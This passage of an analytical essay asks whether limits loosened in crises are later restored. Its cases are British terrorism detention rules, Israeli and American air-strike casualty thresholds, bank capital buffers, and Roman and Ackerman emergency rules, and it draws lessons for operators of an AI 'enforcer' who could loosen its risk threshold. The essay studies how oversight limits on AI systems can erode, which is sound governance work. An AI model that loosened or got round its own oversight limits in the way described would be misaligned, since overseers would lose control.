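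The second half fits less well. Section 215 and the 28-day limit were both later scaled back, which supports Posner and Vermeule's doubts about a general ratchet, and the British limit did not rise after 2017. However, lawmakers can respond to an attack by loosening other limits while leaving the detention limit alone, so a count based on detention alone would miss some changes. Released prisoners carried out two attacks in London, in November 2019 and February 2020. Less than a month after the second, Parliament ended automatic early release for terrorism offenders, including those already serving sentences.

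Courts also restored some limits on powers that had no expiry date. Under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, British police could stop and search people in designated areas without suspicion. According to the Home Office review, police made about 42,000 of these searches in 2006–07 and more than 250,000 two years later, but none in Great Britain had led to a conviction for a terrorism offense. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in a case brought by two people who had been searched, and the government replaced it with a much narrower one. As with rationing, many people had felt the effects directly.

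### Whether expiry clauses lead to real reviews

The general case for these clauses is that legislators know little just after a crisis and will know more later. The law professor Jacob Gersen suggests in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a temporary law lets legislators act quickly and then learn from the results. This works only if somebody collects the information and legislators see it. Britain published how often police used the longer detention period, but Congress renewed section 215 without comparable public information until Snowden supplied it.

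In Canada, an expiry clause led to a real review that restored a limit, but such a clause can't stop a government from loosening the limit again after a later attack. After September 11, Canada gave police new powers for five years to arrest people preventively and to compel witnesses to testify. Police had hardly used them by 2007, when the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let them expire. Six years later the government brought similar powers back, and the final vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

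Expiry dates can also improve a power that is renewed. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's rules for approving searches of Americans' data into law. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. It had begun to tighten its procedures before the renewal, so the new law doesn't explain the whole drop, but the approaching deadline gave critics some leverage.

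American state governments ran the largest experiment with automatic expiry. Colorado passed a law in 1976 under which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and most other states soon followed. In 1982 Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, reported that states had closed nearly one in five of the agencies they reviewed. Several states later dropped the reviews because they took too much time and money. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards with few defenders, so the results are better evidence about small agencies than about powers that a government badly wants to keep.

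Britain's bans on terrorist organizations had no expiry date. The Home Office reviewed each ban internally every year, but by 2011 only one group had got off the list in a decade. That had taken seven barristers, a seven-day hearing and a judgment of almost 150 pages. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2010* (2011), David Anderson, who had succeeded Lord Carlile as independent reviewer, recommended that each ban should end after a set period unless the Home Secretary could persuade Parliament to continue it. He argued that officials were already doing much of the work this would require, and that a deadline would "concentrate minds". The government didn't adopt the proposal.

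## Limits on expected civilian deaths in air strikes

A military commander can change a limit on force within hours, whereas every change to Britain's detention limit took months or years. On October 7, 2023, about seven hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers put up to 20 civilians at risk in a single air strike. It tightened the rule within a month and again in January 2024, but at the end of 2024 the limits were still much looser than before the war.

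### What the number does

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Chatham House (2018) breaks this proportionality test into steps. Planners estimate the harm the attack would foreseeably cause, give that harm a weight, and balance it against the weight of the advantage. No number of deaths is lawful or unlawful in itself. Five expected deaths might be excessive if the target is a lookout, but not if the target is a general about to launch an offensive.

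Officers under pressure need something simpler to apply. According to Lawfare, the United States and its partners in Afghanistan and Iraq therefore developed the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths for a given operation or type of attack. An officer of a certain rank can approve a strike if the expected deaths are below this number, but has to ask someone more senior if they are above it. Commanders can loosen this kind of limit by raising the number or by letting lower ranks approve strikes.

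Graham (2018) argues that commanders must not treat the cut-off for expected civilian deaths as a presumptive or conclusive legal test, so a strike that falls below it still needs its own assessment. The danger is that tired officers will treat the cut-off as an allowance. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed these cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, after using them widely against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It is hard to say whether this loosened the limits on strikes, because it removed a ceiling but also a figure that officers could mistake for permission.

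### The order of October 7

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, is the fullest public account of the Israeli changes. It draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. The magazine +972 had reported a permissive casualty policy in April 2024, in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024).

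| Date | Rule, according to the Times investigation |
|---|---|
| Before October 7, 2023 | Many strikes go ahead only if officers expect no civilian harm; the limit is sometimes 5 and rarely 10 or more |
| October 7 | Mid-ranking officers can risk up to 20 civilians per strike |
| October 8 | All strikes together can endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| October 10 | The daily cap ends |
| November 5 | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to infantry |
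| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

Before the order, Israeli protocols already had four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to 5, up to 10 and up to 20. The order made the highest level standard and gave officers more freedom to use it than they had ever had. It also widened the list of targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers, but officers could now bomb the lowest-ranking fighters at home with their families.

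In 2014 the air force bombed the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It first telephoned two neighbors and dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On October 10, 2023, it bombed a house he was visiting without any warning. The strike killed him and, according to his brother, 20 members of his extended family. His group had just taken part in the October 7 attack, so an officer could easily blame the old precautions for his escape in 2014.

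The daily cap of 500 expected civilian deaths limited the total, which a limit on each strike can't do. At 20 expected deaths a strike, it would have allowed 25 strikes a day. Military officials described the cap to Kingsley as a precaution, though the law professor Michael Schmitt warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. Once the cap was gone, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. A limit on each decision by an AI enforcer has the same weakness as a limit on each strike, because operators can double the total risk by having the enforcer make twice as many decisions.

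The military also loosened the next constraint, its supply of vetted targets. It used up much of its list within days, then relied on automated systems, some of them using AI, to help locate thousands more. The military says people always verified the results. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied between units.

Senior generals or politicians approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders, expecting each strike to endanger more than 100 civilians. One such strike killed Ibrahim Biari in the Jabalia refugee camp on October 31, 2023. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that it also killed at least 125 other people. An unnamed Israeli soldier told Le Monde that the estimate before the strike was 300 casualties and that commanders allowed several hundred for the most senior Hamas officers, according to *İsrailli askerler, ordunun Gazze'deki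 saldırılarını "sivil kayıpları" bilerek yaptığını anlattı* (Yiğit, 2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer said the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. On that view, the attack was evidence about the enemy, and each target was worth more than it would have been a week earlier.

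That argument is strongest for commanders and rocket sites. It is weaker for a junior fighter at home or a man suspected of handling Hamas's money, whom the military also counted as targets. Other motives played some part. Five senior officers described the mood in the military with the same slang phrase, which means an attack without restraint, and n-tv's *Beschlossen, alle Gebäude über dem Tunnel zu zerstören* (2026) reports that soldiers also spoke of revenge in their testimony.

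### A limit on an estimate

The Israeli limit applied to the number of civilians officers expected to kill. If an estimate counts only half the people in a building, a limit of 20 allows a strike that endangers 40. Undercounting therefore loosens the limit without changing its number, much as switching to a new reference model does in AI training.

According to Kingsley, the estimates got worse. In earlier campaigns, the military often watched a specific building closely. In 2023, it commonly divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one, and assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. This method ignored that families tend to crowd together during a war, and it depended on people having power and a working phone network.

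On November 16, 2023, the military bombed a street in the Zeitoun district. It said the target was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in one house there before the war. Most of the neighborhood's residents had left, so the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of remaining civilians. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside the house and that at least 42 of them died.

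American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the method from November on, and Israeli air force analysts pressed for more drone surveillance. But the military's reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the officers choosing targets had almost no way to learn how wrong their estimates were.

The definition of a militant could also change. One of four intelligence soldiers who spoke to the newspaper Haaretz recalled that the criteria for classifying somebody as a terrorist loosened quickly, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti* (2026). Reclassifying a civilian as a militant lowers the number of expected civilian deaths, even though the same people are in the building.

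### What came back by the end of 2024

The two later changes partly reversed the loosening. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for most strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer, and before the war the limit had rarely been as high as 10.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* highlights a count the group contributed to the Times investigation, of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as Airwars had recorded anywhere in a comparable period since it began work a decade earlier. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months of the war. Israel disputes the ministry's figures, which do not separate civilians from fighters.

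It is much less certain how much of this the limit of 20 caused. The military fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. In the first two weeks, 90% were bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. Monthly use fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November to under 2,500 between February and May 2024, while the rules were also getting stricter. Deaths could have fallen because of the stricter rules, because the air force was saving ammunition, or because it had already hit many of its targets. These changes happened at the same time, and nobody has published the records that might separate their effects.

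By the test for a ratchet, the limits had been only partly restored by 2024 and were still much looser than they had originally been. The fear of an invasion from several sides had eased by then, but the war continued, so the military could still argue that its original reason for loosening them applied. A ceasefire in October 2025 made that argument harder to defend.

### Who has to approve a strike

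Israel kept striking Gaza after the ceasefire, often several times a day. On August 4, 2026, Yehoshua reported in *Israel restricts targeted killings in Gaza amid dispute over withdrawal, Hamas disarmament* that troops could now strike only immediate threats, and that anything broader needed approval from the chief of staff and political leaders. Until that week, another senior officer could approve targeted killings, according to The Yeshiva World's *TIGHTER CONTROLS*.

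The tighter approval rule had an immediate effect. Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*, quotes an officer who remembered daily killings and explained that "when you do not have to ask too high up, you act". Another officer said there had been no strike for several days. The officers also expected Hamas to use the quiet to rebuild, which would give them an argument for loosening the rule again.

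The first strike that the chief of staff approved under the new rule killed a Hamas cell commander in Beit Lahia on August 12. Yehoshua's Hebrew report, *התקיפה הראשונה בעזה שדרשה את אישור הרמטכ"ל* (2026), attributes the restriction to an order from the prime minister and defense minister under American pressure. Military sources told him that the halt to targeted killings was temporary and that troops needed no senior approval to stop an immediate threat. Yet this strike needed approval even though the military justified it as removing an immediate threat, so the exception may be narrower in practice than stated.

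Those sources counted 790 targets struck and 514 militants killed since the ceasefire. *Israeli Attacks Kill 10 Palestinians Across Gaza* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the anti-war site Antiwar.com, reports that Gaza's health ministry put the number of Palestinians killed since the ceasefire at 1,705 in late November. The two death counts cover different periods and only the first is limited to militants, so the difference between them is not the number of civilians killed.

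For strikes that aren't urgent, the August rule was stricter than anything in the Times account of the war. But it changed who decides without changing how many civilian deaths they may accept, so it didn't restore the old limit. Israel has not published a current number. *Israel says it killed alleged Hamas members despite Gaza 'ceasefire'* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that Israel was still announcing the deaths of alleged Hamas members on November 27. It is unclear whether the chief of staff still had to approve such strikes.

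An enforcer's operators could loosen its limit in the same way, by delegating the power to grant exceptions. Suppose the written limit is q = 0.1, but the agency's director can authorize q = 0.01 in exceptional cases and does so for 1% of decisions. With the earlier base risk of 0.001, the average bound on serious harm is 0.0109 per decision, barely above the 0.01 that applies without exceptions. After a breach, the agency lets duty officers grant the exception too, and they use it for 30% of decisions. The average bound rises to 0.037, close to the effect of two breaches in the model, while the official limit remains 0.1.

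### Afghanistan in 2009 and 2017

American commanders in Afghanistan tightened their rules on air strikes while the war was going badly. President Hamid Karzai had complained about civilian deaths for years, and in May 2009 an air strike in Farah province killed dozens of civilians, though the Afghan government and the American military disagreed about how many. That July the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, allowed air strikes on houses only in narrow circumstances. He argued that the coalition could win battles and still lose the war if it alienated the population.

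The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed about 550 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2008 and about 360 in 2009, although many more foreign troops were fighting by then. McChrystal's directive can't explain the whole decline, because it covered only half of 2009 and earlier commanders had already issued milder instructions. Total civilian deaths rose in 2009 because insurgents killed more civilians.

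Many soldiers objected that the restrictions put them in danger. In 2010 McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, kept the main rule but barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Some had evidently been setting tighter limits than the commanding general's, presumably because they expected to be blamed for a civilian death. Delegation can therefore tighten a limit as well as loosen it, depending on what subordinates fear.

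By 2017 the Taliban were gaining ground. In October Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, told Congress he had dropped a rule that generally allowed strikes only when the enemy was close to Afghan or American forces. Aircraft could now attack Taliban fighters in camps and assembly areas. Mattis also put advisers with more Afghan units, so that more of those units could call for air support, and he promised to keep doing everything possible to protect civilians.

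Aircraft under American command released about 1,300 weapons in 2016 and about 7,400 in 2019, by the US Air Force's count. Over the same years, the UN mission's count of civilians killed in air strikes rose from about 250 to 700. Neta Crawford, a political scientist who studied the strikes for Brown University's Costs of War project, blamed the looser rules and an American effort to gain leverage in peace talks. The American military disputed the UN's methods and reported far fewer civilian deaths from its own strikes.

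Both explanations could be partly right. The UN total includes strikes by the growing Afghan air force, which the American rules didn't govern. Civilian deaths also rose more slowly than the number of weapons used, which suggests that the rule change caused harm mainly by permitting more strikes rather than by making each one more deadly. American strikes dropped sharply after the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, so negotiation did more to restrain the bombing than the death toll had, as it also did in Gaza six years later.

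### Why the limits moved in different directions

McChrystal tightened the rules when he came to see the harm his own side did to civilians as a reason it was losing. His headquarters had set up a team the year before to track civilian casualties, and an allied president was publicly complaining about them. Israeli leaders loosened their limits in October 2023 after a successful enemy attack in which about 1,200 people were killed and 250 taken hostage. At that point they had only a careless estimate of the harm their own strikes would do. The American loosening in 2017 was less abrupt, but it also followed gains by the enemy.

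Published death tolls were not enough to get a limit restored. Gaza's health ministry published a toll throughout the war, which PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* gives as more than 73,000 by August 2026. The UN mission documented 700 deaths from air strikes in 2019 without any matching change in the American rules. In both wars, the military could dismiss the figures because someone else had compiled them. Individual officers also faced few consequences for the deaths. At the end of 2024, Israel was known to have fired only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and PBS reports that the military later found no reasonable suspicion of a crime in that case.

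Pressure worked better when it came from someone the decision-makers couldn't ignore, such as Karzai in 2009 or the American government in 2026. An enforcer that wrongly cut off hospitals would need a similar critic, one with its own count of the harm and enough influence over the operators to hold them accountable. Smuggled shipments would attract attention without such a critic, for the reasons described in the earlier model.

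## Bank capital rules that were loosened in a crisis and then restored

The Israeli and American militaries loosened their limits on air strikes without any published plan for tightening them again. Bank regulators designed one of their capital requirements to fall in a crisis and rise again afterwards. Britain cut it to zero in March 2020 and restored it to its normal level by July 2023.

### How the countercyclical buffer works

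Capital is money that a bank's owners have invested or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount, usually a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk, so lowering the requirement loosens the limit.

In the 2008 financial crisis, banks that had lost money protected their remaining capital by lending less, which made the recession worse. The Basel III rules, an international agreement reached in 2010, therefore included a countercyclical capital buffer. This is an extra layer of capital that regulators require banks to build up in good times and allow them to draw on in bad ones. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets its size.

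According to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023), a cut in the buffer rate takes effect immediately, while a rise normally takes effect after 12 months, which gives banks time to build the capital out of profits. When the committee cuts the rate, it must also announce a period in which it doesn't expect to raise it, so that banks feel able to use the capital. It has to set the rate every quarter, even if nothing changes, and it publishes its reasons.

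Loosening is therefore faster than tightening, as in the two-way rule for an enforcer. The committee has also said it means to return to a neutral rate of about 2%, which it considers suitable when risks are neither unusually high nor unusually low.

### Two cuts and two returns

The committee has been through this cycle twice.

| Decision | New rate | In force from | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
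| March 2016 | 0.5% | Due in March 2017, but never took effect | Risks returning to normal |
| July 2016 | 0% | Immediately | Britain had voted to leave the European Union |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 | Normal risks |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 | Normal risks |
| December 2019 | 2% | Due in December 2020, but never took effect | The committee had doubled its normal rate to 2% |
| March 2020 | 0% | Immediately | Start of the pandemic |
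| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 | Recovery, with a new variant of the virus spreading |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 | Recovery, with energy prices rising |

When it announced the 2020 cut, the Bank of England (2020) estimated that the released capital could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to businesses in 2019. Its supervisors tried to tie the loosening to its purpose by telling banks not to respond by raising dividends or bonuses. The American emergency laws lacked an effective tie of this kind, and presidents used old declarations for new wars. The committee also said that it would not reverse any of the cut before March 2022.

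By December 2021 the committee judged that the weaknesses that could amplify a shock had returned to their level just before the pandemic. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021) says this would justify a rate of about 2%. But the course of the pandemic was still uncertain, so the committee raised the rate only to 1%. It said it expected to raise the rate to 2% in the second quarter of 2022 if the economy recovered roughly as forecast.

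The economy did worse than that. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy prices jumped, and growth forecasts fell. The committee had a good excuse to wait, but it still raised the rate to 2% in July. The Bank of England (2022) said it was the right time to "lock in resilience" and that it was ready to raise or lower the rate.

By the test for a ratchet, this limit was fully restored. It ended up tighter than before, since the rate in force when the pandemic began was 1%. But the new 2% rate did not take effect until forty months after the cut. In the enforcer model, with a breach in 5% of months, operators would expect two more breaches in that time.

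### Why the limit came back

The stated normal level probably helped most in getting the rule restored. Because the committee started from 2% in December 2021, it had to explain why it was going only halfway. For Britain's detention limit, the starting point was the loosened 14 days instead of the original 7.

The committee had also publicly told banks to expect 2% by the middle of 2022, so it would have had to explain a delay to people who had already planned for the rise.

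Regular review mattered too, but it isn't enough alone, since American presidents review national emergencies every year and keep renewing them. Unlike a president renewing his own powers, the members of the Financial Policy Committee gain nothing personally from a low buffer. Banks do gain, because they can pay spare capital out to shareholders, but they have no vote on the buffer rate.

Circumstances also made the requirement easier to restore. The government paid the wages of workers sent home and guaranteed many business loans, so banks lost far less than they had feared, and the capital ratios of the large British banks rose during 2020. Restoring the requirement would be harder after a crisis that used up banks' capital. The buffer could then stay low for many years, because the Bank of England's policy is to set the pace of its return according to how fast banks can rebuild capital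 while still lending.

### Whether banks used the capital

Restoring a limit is less impressive if loosening it achieved nothing. Regulators want banks to draw on their buffers in a crisis, but the rules discourage this. Under the British rules, a bank that falls below its combined buffers can pay out only part of its profits. The permitted share drops from 60% to 40%, 20% and then zero as its capital falls further.

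Suppose a bank must hold a permanent buffer of 2.5% and a countercyclical buffer of 2%, and it holds exactly that 4.5%. If it loses 1.5%, it has two-thirds of its buffers left and can distribute only 40% of its profits. If the committee then releases the countercyclical buffer, the requirement falls to 2.5%, and the restriction disappears because the bank still has 3%. A formal release should therefore have more effect than an official telling banks that they may use their buffers.

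Research on the pandemic mostly supports this. In *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (2022), Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues found that euro-area banks with little capital above their buffers lent less to companies than banks with more. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021) found a similar pattern in American banks' lending to smaller firms. Banks evidently avoided dipping into their buffers, even though supervisors had encouraged them to do so.

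The evidence that releasing buffers increased lending is weaker. A 2022 review by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, found some signs that it did. But governments guaranteed loans and central banks offered cheap funding in the same weeks, so the effect of releasing the buffers is hard to isolate. In Britain, some of the £190 billion of extra lending capacity may never have been needed.

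Many countries had no countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic arrived. Under the original Basel approach, regulators would raise the buffer when credit was growing too fast and could otherwise leave it at zero. The pandemic came from outside the financial system and did not follow a credit boom, so the rate was zero in the United States, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. These countries had to rely on other measures, such as telling banks they could draw on buffers that formally stayed in force.

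The Bank of England gives another reason for a normal rate above zero. Banks take time to build capital, so a committee that starts from zero when risks are already rising might have to demand a lot of it quickly, which costs more. Since 2020 several countries, including Spain and the Netherlands, have also adopted a normal rate above zero.

This suggests that an enforcer's normal limit should be tighter than the loosest setting its designers could tolerate for a short time, because operators who start at that setting cannot safely loosen it further in a crisis. If q is normally 0.1 and drops to 0.025 for two months of the year, the bound on serious harm averages 0.015 per decision over the year, compared with 0.04 if q stays at 0.025.

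### The buffer in 2026, and the requirements beneath it

The UK's countercyclical capital buffer has stayed at 2%. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) confirms that rate, and Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports that the committee kept it there on November 26.

On the same day, however, the committee announced plans to lower other requirements. It judges the whole system against a benchmark for Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee set the benchmark in 2015 at about 14% of risk-weighted assets, which was already lower than other estimates of the best level. It cut the benchmark to about 13% in December 2025.

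The November proposals would bring actual requirements into line with this lower benchmark. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that they would reduce Tier 1 requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point in normal times. They would do this partly by lowering the minimum for domestic lending, explicitly to offset the 2% buffer.

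Someone who followed only the buffer would see the limit fully restored, even though total required capital was about to fall. AI developers can make a similar change by keeping the KL penalty but replacing the reference model.

The committee has reasonable arguments for the change. Regulators now measure some risks better than in 2015, when the benchmark included an allowance for gaps in measurement. Capital in the buffer is also more useful in a crisis than capital in the minimum, because the committee can release it. Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026) describes regulators' plan to make a second buffer releasable as well, and to rebuild it over several years with 12 months' notice of each stage.

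The timing is harder to defend, because the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published with the proposals, warns of a higher risk that several weaknesses in the financial system will cause trouble at once. The committee also faced pressure from the government. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter of October 28, the government asked for further proposals on overlapping requirements for domestic lending and said it wanted "internationally competitive" rules.

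The committee had already identified those overlaps, so the letter doesn't prove that ministers dictated the result. The committee also set a limit, warning that reducing requirements "much further would risk financial instability" (Financial News, *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors*, 2026). No crisis prompted the change, so it isn't a ratchet in the sense used for the enforcer. It looks more like the revisions that AI companies made to their safety rules because of competitors. A committee can be well protected from the banks and still feel competitive pressure through the government.

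### The American exemption that ended on time

In 2020, American regulators loosened a different rule, the supplementary leverage ratio. It compares a large bank's capital with its total assets and some other commitments, without weighting them by risk. The parent companies of the biggest banks needed a ratio of 5%.

Early in the pandemic, investors sold huge quantities of US government bonds (Treasuries), and customers moved cash into bank deposits. Banks that bought the bonds or took the deposits got bigger, which lowered their leverage ratios. On April 1, 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) let banks' parent companies leave Treasuries and their deposits at the central bank out of the calculation until March 31, 2021. In May, the regulators extended similar relief to the banks those companies own.

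Suppose a company has $3,000 billion of assets and $150 billion of capital, which is the required 5%. If $500 billion of the assets are Treasuries and deposits at the Federal Reserve, the exemption raises its ratio to 6%, because only the other $2,500 billion count. It can then add $500 billion of other assets before it reaches the limit again, even though the requirement is still 5%.

As the deadline approached, banks and their trade groups lobbied for an extension, and Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged regulators to refuse. On March 19, 2021, the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that the exemption would end as scheduled.

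Regulators could restore the rule by doing nothing, as with Britain's 28-day detention limit. They could also see that the reason for the exemption had gone, because anyone could check from prices and trading volumes that the Treasury market had stabilized.

### The permanent loosening of 2025

In its 2021 announcement, the Federal Reserve promised to seek comments soon on adjusting the ratio permanently. According to ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, the Fed's reason was that the amount of Treasuries and central bank deposits had grown so much that the rule's design might need to change.

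The change came four and a half years later. The 5% requirement for parent companies consisted of a 3% minimum and a 2% buffer. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025), regulators replaced the buffer with half of an existing surcharge that depends on how important a bank is to the global financial system. They capped the new buffer at 1% for the banks these companies own. The rule took effect on April 1, 2026, and has no expiry date.

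A company with a 2% surcharge now needs 4% instead of 5%. With $150 billion of capital, it could hold $3,750 billion of assets, so in this example the permanent change gives it more room than the exemption did. Other capital rules would often stop it from using all of that room.

The regulators said they changed the ratio mainly because it discouraged low-risk business such as trading Treasuries (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*, 2025). The ratio requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size, so a bank at the limit has an incentive to choose the loan, which pays more. For this reason, Miran (2025) argued in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that the ratio shouldn't normally be the rule that constrains banks. Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, voted for the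 change but also wanted to permanently exclude Treasuries and central bank deposits from the ratio, as the 2020 exemption had done temporarily.

Two other governors opposed the rule, each in a statement titled *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*. Barr (2025) objected that it cut the capital required at the largest companies' banks by $219 billion and weakened a useful backstop. He doubted that it would make the Treasury market more resilient, and said he could have supported a much smaller adjustment. Cook (2025) had also hoped to support a recalibration, but thought this one reduced the banks' capital too far.

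The 2025 rule is arguably a delayed ratchet. Banks wanted a looser ratio and got one temporarily in an emergency. It expired on schedule, but they obtained a permanent version after a change of government. The 2020 exemption also gave supporters a precedent.

The evidence for recalibration is stronger. The Federal Reserve and another regulator proposed replacing the fixed buffer with half the surcharge in April 2018, two years before the pandemic, so the idea can't have come from the emergency. They adopted that formula in 2025. Treasuries held by the public had also grown from about $17 trillion at the end of 2019 to about $30 trillion, a lasting change in what the rule applies to. Both dissenters accepted that some adjustment could be right.

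The dissenters disagreed with the majority about how much to loosen the rule, which is harder to settle. Barr's doubts will look too pessimistic if the Treasury market holds up in the next panic because banks buy more bonds, but the saving will look very costly if a large bank fails with less capital than the old rule required. Regulators also didn't provide for the old rule to return automatically if the reason for loosening it weakens, for example if banks use the extra room for riskier business instead of buying Treasury bonds.

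### What an enforcer's operators would lack

Regulators could check whether the crisis had passed using figures for business failures, missed loan payments, bond prices and new lending, and they could simulate a worse shock. In the Bank of England's 2021 test, a simulated pandemic much more severe than the real one reduced the large banks' main capital ratio by 5.5 percentage points to 10.5%, above the 7.6% they needed. An enforcer's operators have no comparable test of whether smugglers have given up or are only waiting.

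Twelve months' notice helped banks prepare for a higher buffer. The virus couldn't respond to the notice, and nobody timed an attack to it, but a smuggler could take advantage of a similar announcement. Suppose operators announce that q will return from 0.01 to 0.1 on March 1. The smuggler with the well-hidden shipment in the earlier example would face certain interception in February but only a one in ten chance in March, and would wait. The operators could keep the date secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether they had kept to it.

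There is also a limit to how far the committee can loosen the countercyclical buffer. It can't cut the buffer below zero, and releasing it leaves the other requirements in place, including a Tier 1 minimum of 6%. Regulators can weaken those only through a separate process, with published proposals and a consultation. The quantile threshold has no equivalent limit past which operators would need a different kind of permission to loosen it further.

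## Rules that make a loosened limit lapse, applied to an AI enforcer

An enforcer's designers could set a rule in advance that further loosening requires wider agreement the longer a limit has stayed loosened. Ackerman worked out a rule of this kind for emergency powers, and South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. Ackerman drew on the Roman Republic, where a dictator's emergency power ended after six months and nobody could extend it.

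### The Roman dictator's six months

In a crisis, the Roman Senate could ask the two consuls, who jointly headed the government for a year, to appoint a dictator. The appointing consul couldn't choose himself, so consuls had good reason to resist unless Rome needed a dictator. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and couldn't launch an offensive war. Antal (2025), in *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures on Democracy and Legal Systems*, adds that the dictator's decrees lost their force when he stepped down.

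By Ackerman's count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them broke the six-month rule or named another dictator at the end of his term. But the Romans stopped using the office after 202 BC. From 121 BC the Senate responded to some crises with a decree that urged the consuls to protect the state but set no fixed term.

The dictatorship came back in 82 BC without its time limit. Lucius Cornelius Sulla, whose army had just won a civil war, got the people's assembly to make him dictator for as long as he needed to rewrite the constitution. He eventually resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then took a ten-year term, and in 44 BC became dictator for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the office.

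The six-month rule worked as long as the consuls and the Senate controlled the appointment. Sulla and Caesar didn't need to renew an ordinary dictator's term, because they had armies and could create a new kind of dictatorship under the old name.

Ackerman doesn't want to copy the Roman system, since a modern democracy would gain little by replacing an experienced leader during a crisis. But the Roman rule that officials can't give themselves emergency power would be easy to apply to an AI enforcer. The operators could ask for a looser limit, and a separate board that gains nothing from the change could decide.

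### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's proposal lets the executive act alone only until the legislature can meet. After that, each extension needs more votes than the one before.

| Period | Support needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature isn't in session | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

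The rule makes a permanent emergency very unlikely but still allows a long one if nearly everybody agrees it is necessary. Ackerman also expects that a president who will soon need the opposition's votes will have a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who voted for the emergency after the attack can oppose a later extension without looking weak.

When an emergency ends, the threshold for declaring a new one falls gradually, on the same schedule. If the last vote needed 80%, a new declaration needs 70% after two months, and a simple majority is enough again only after six months. Without this rule, a government that lost a vote could declare a new emergency the next day.

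Ackerman cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard as evidence that enough legislators would resist. In the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, 115 members of the House of Representatives took the group's side on 80% of the issues it scored. If all 435 members vote, 88 opponents are enough to defeat a motion that needs 80% of the vote.

In *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, Minow (2006) doubts Ackerman's assumption that people grow calmer with time, and points out that Congress renewed and expanded the Patriot Act's powers more than four years after the attacks. But the House votes suggest that support had fallen. The House passed the Act by 357 to 66 (84% of votes cast) in October 2001, and the main renewal bill by 251 to 174 (59%) in December 2005. The renewal would have failed in the House at any of Ackerman's higher thresholds, although the Senate approved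 it by 89 to 10.

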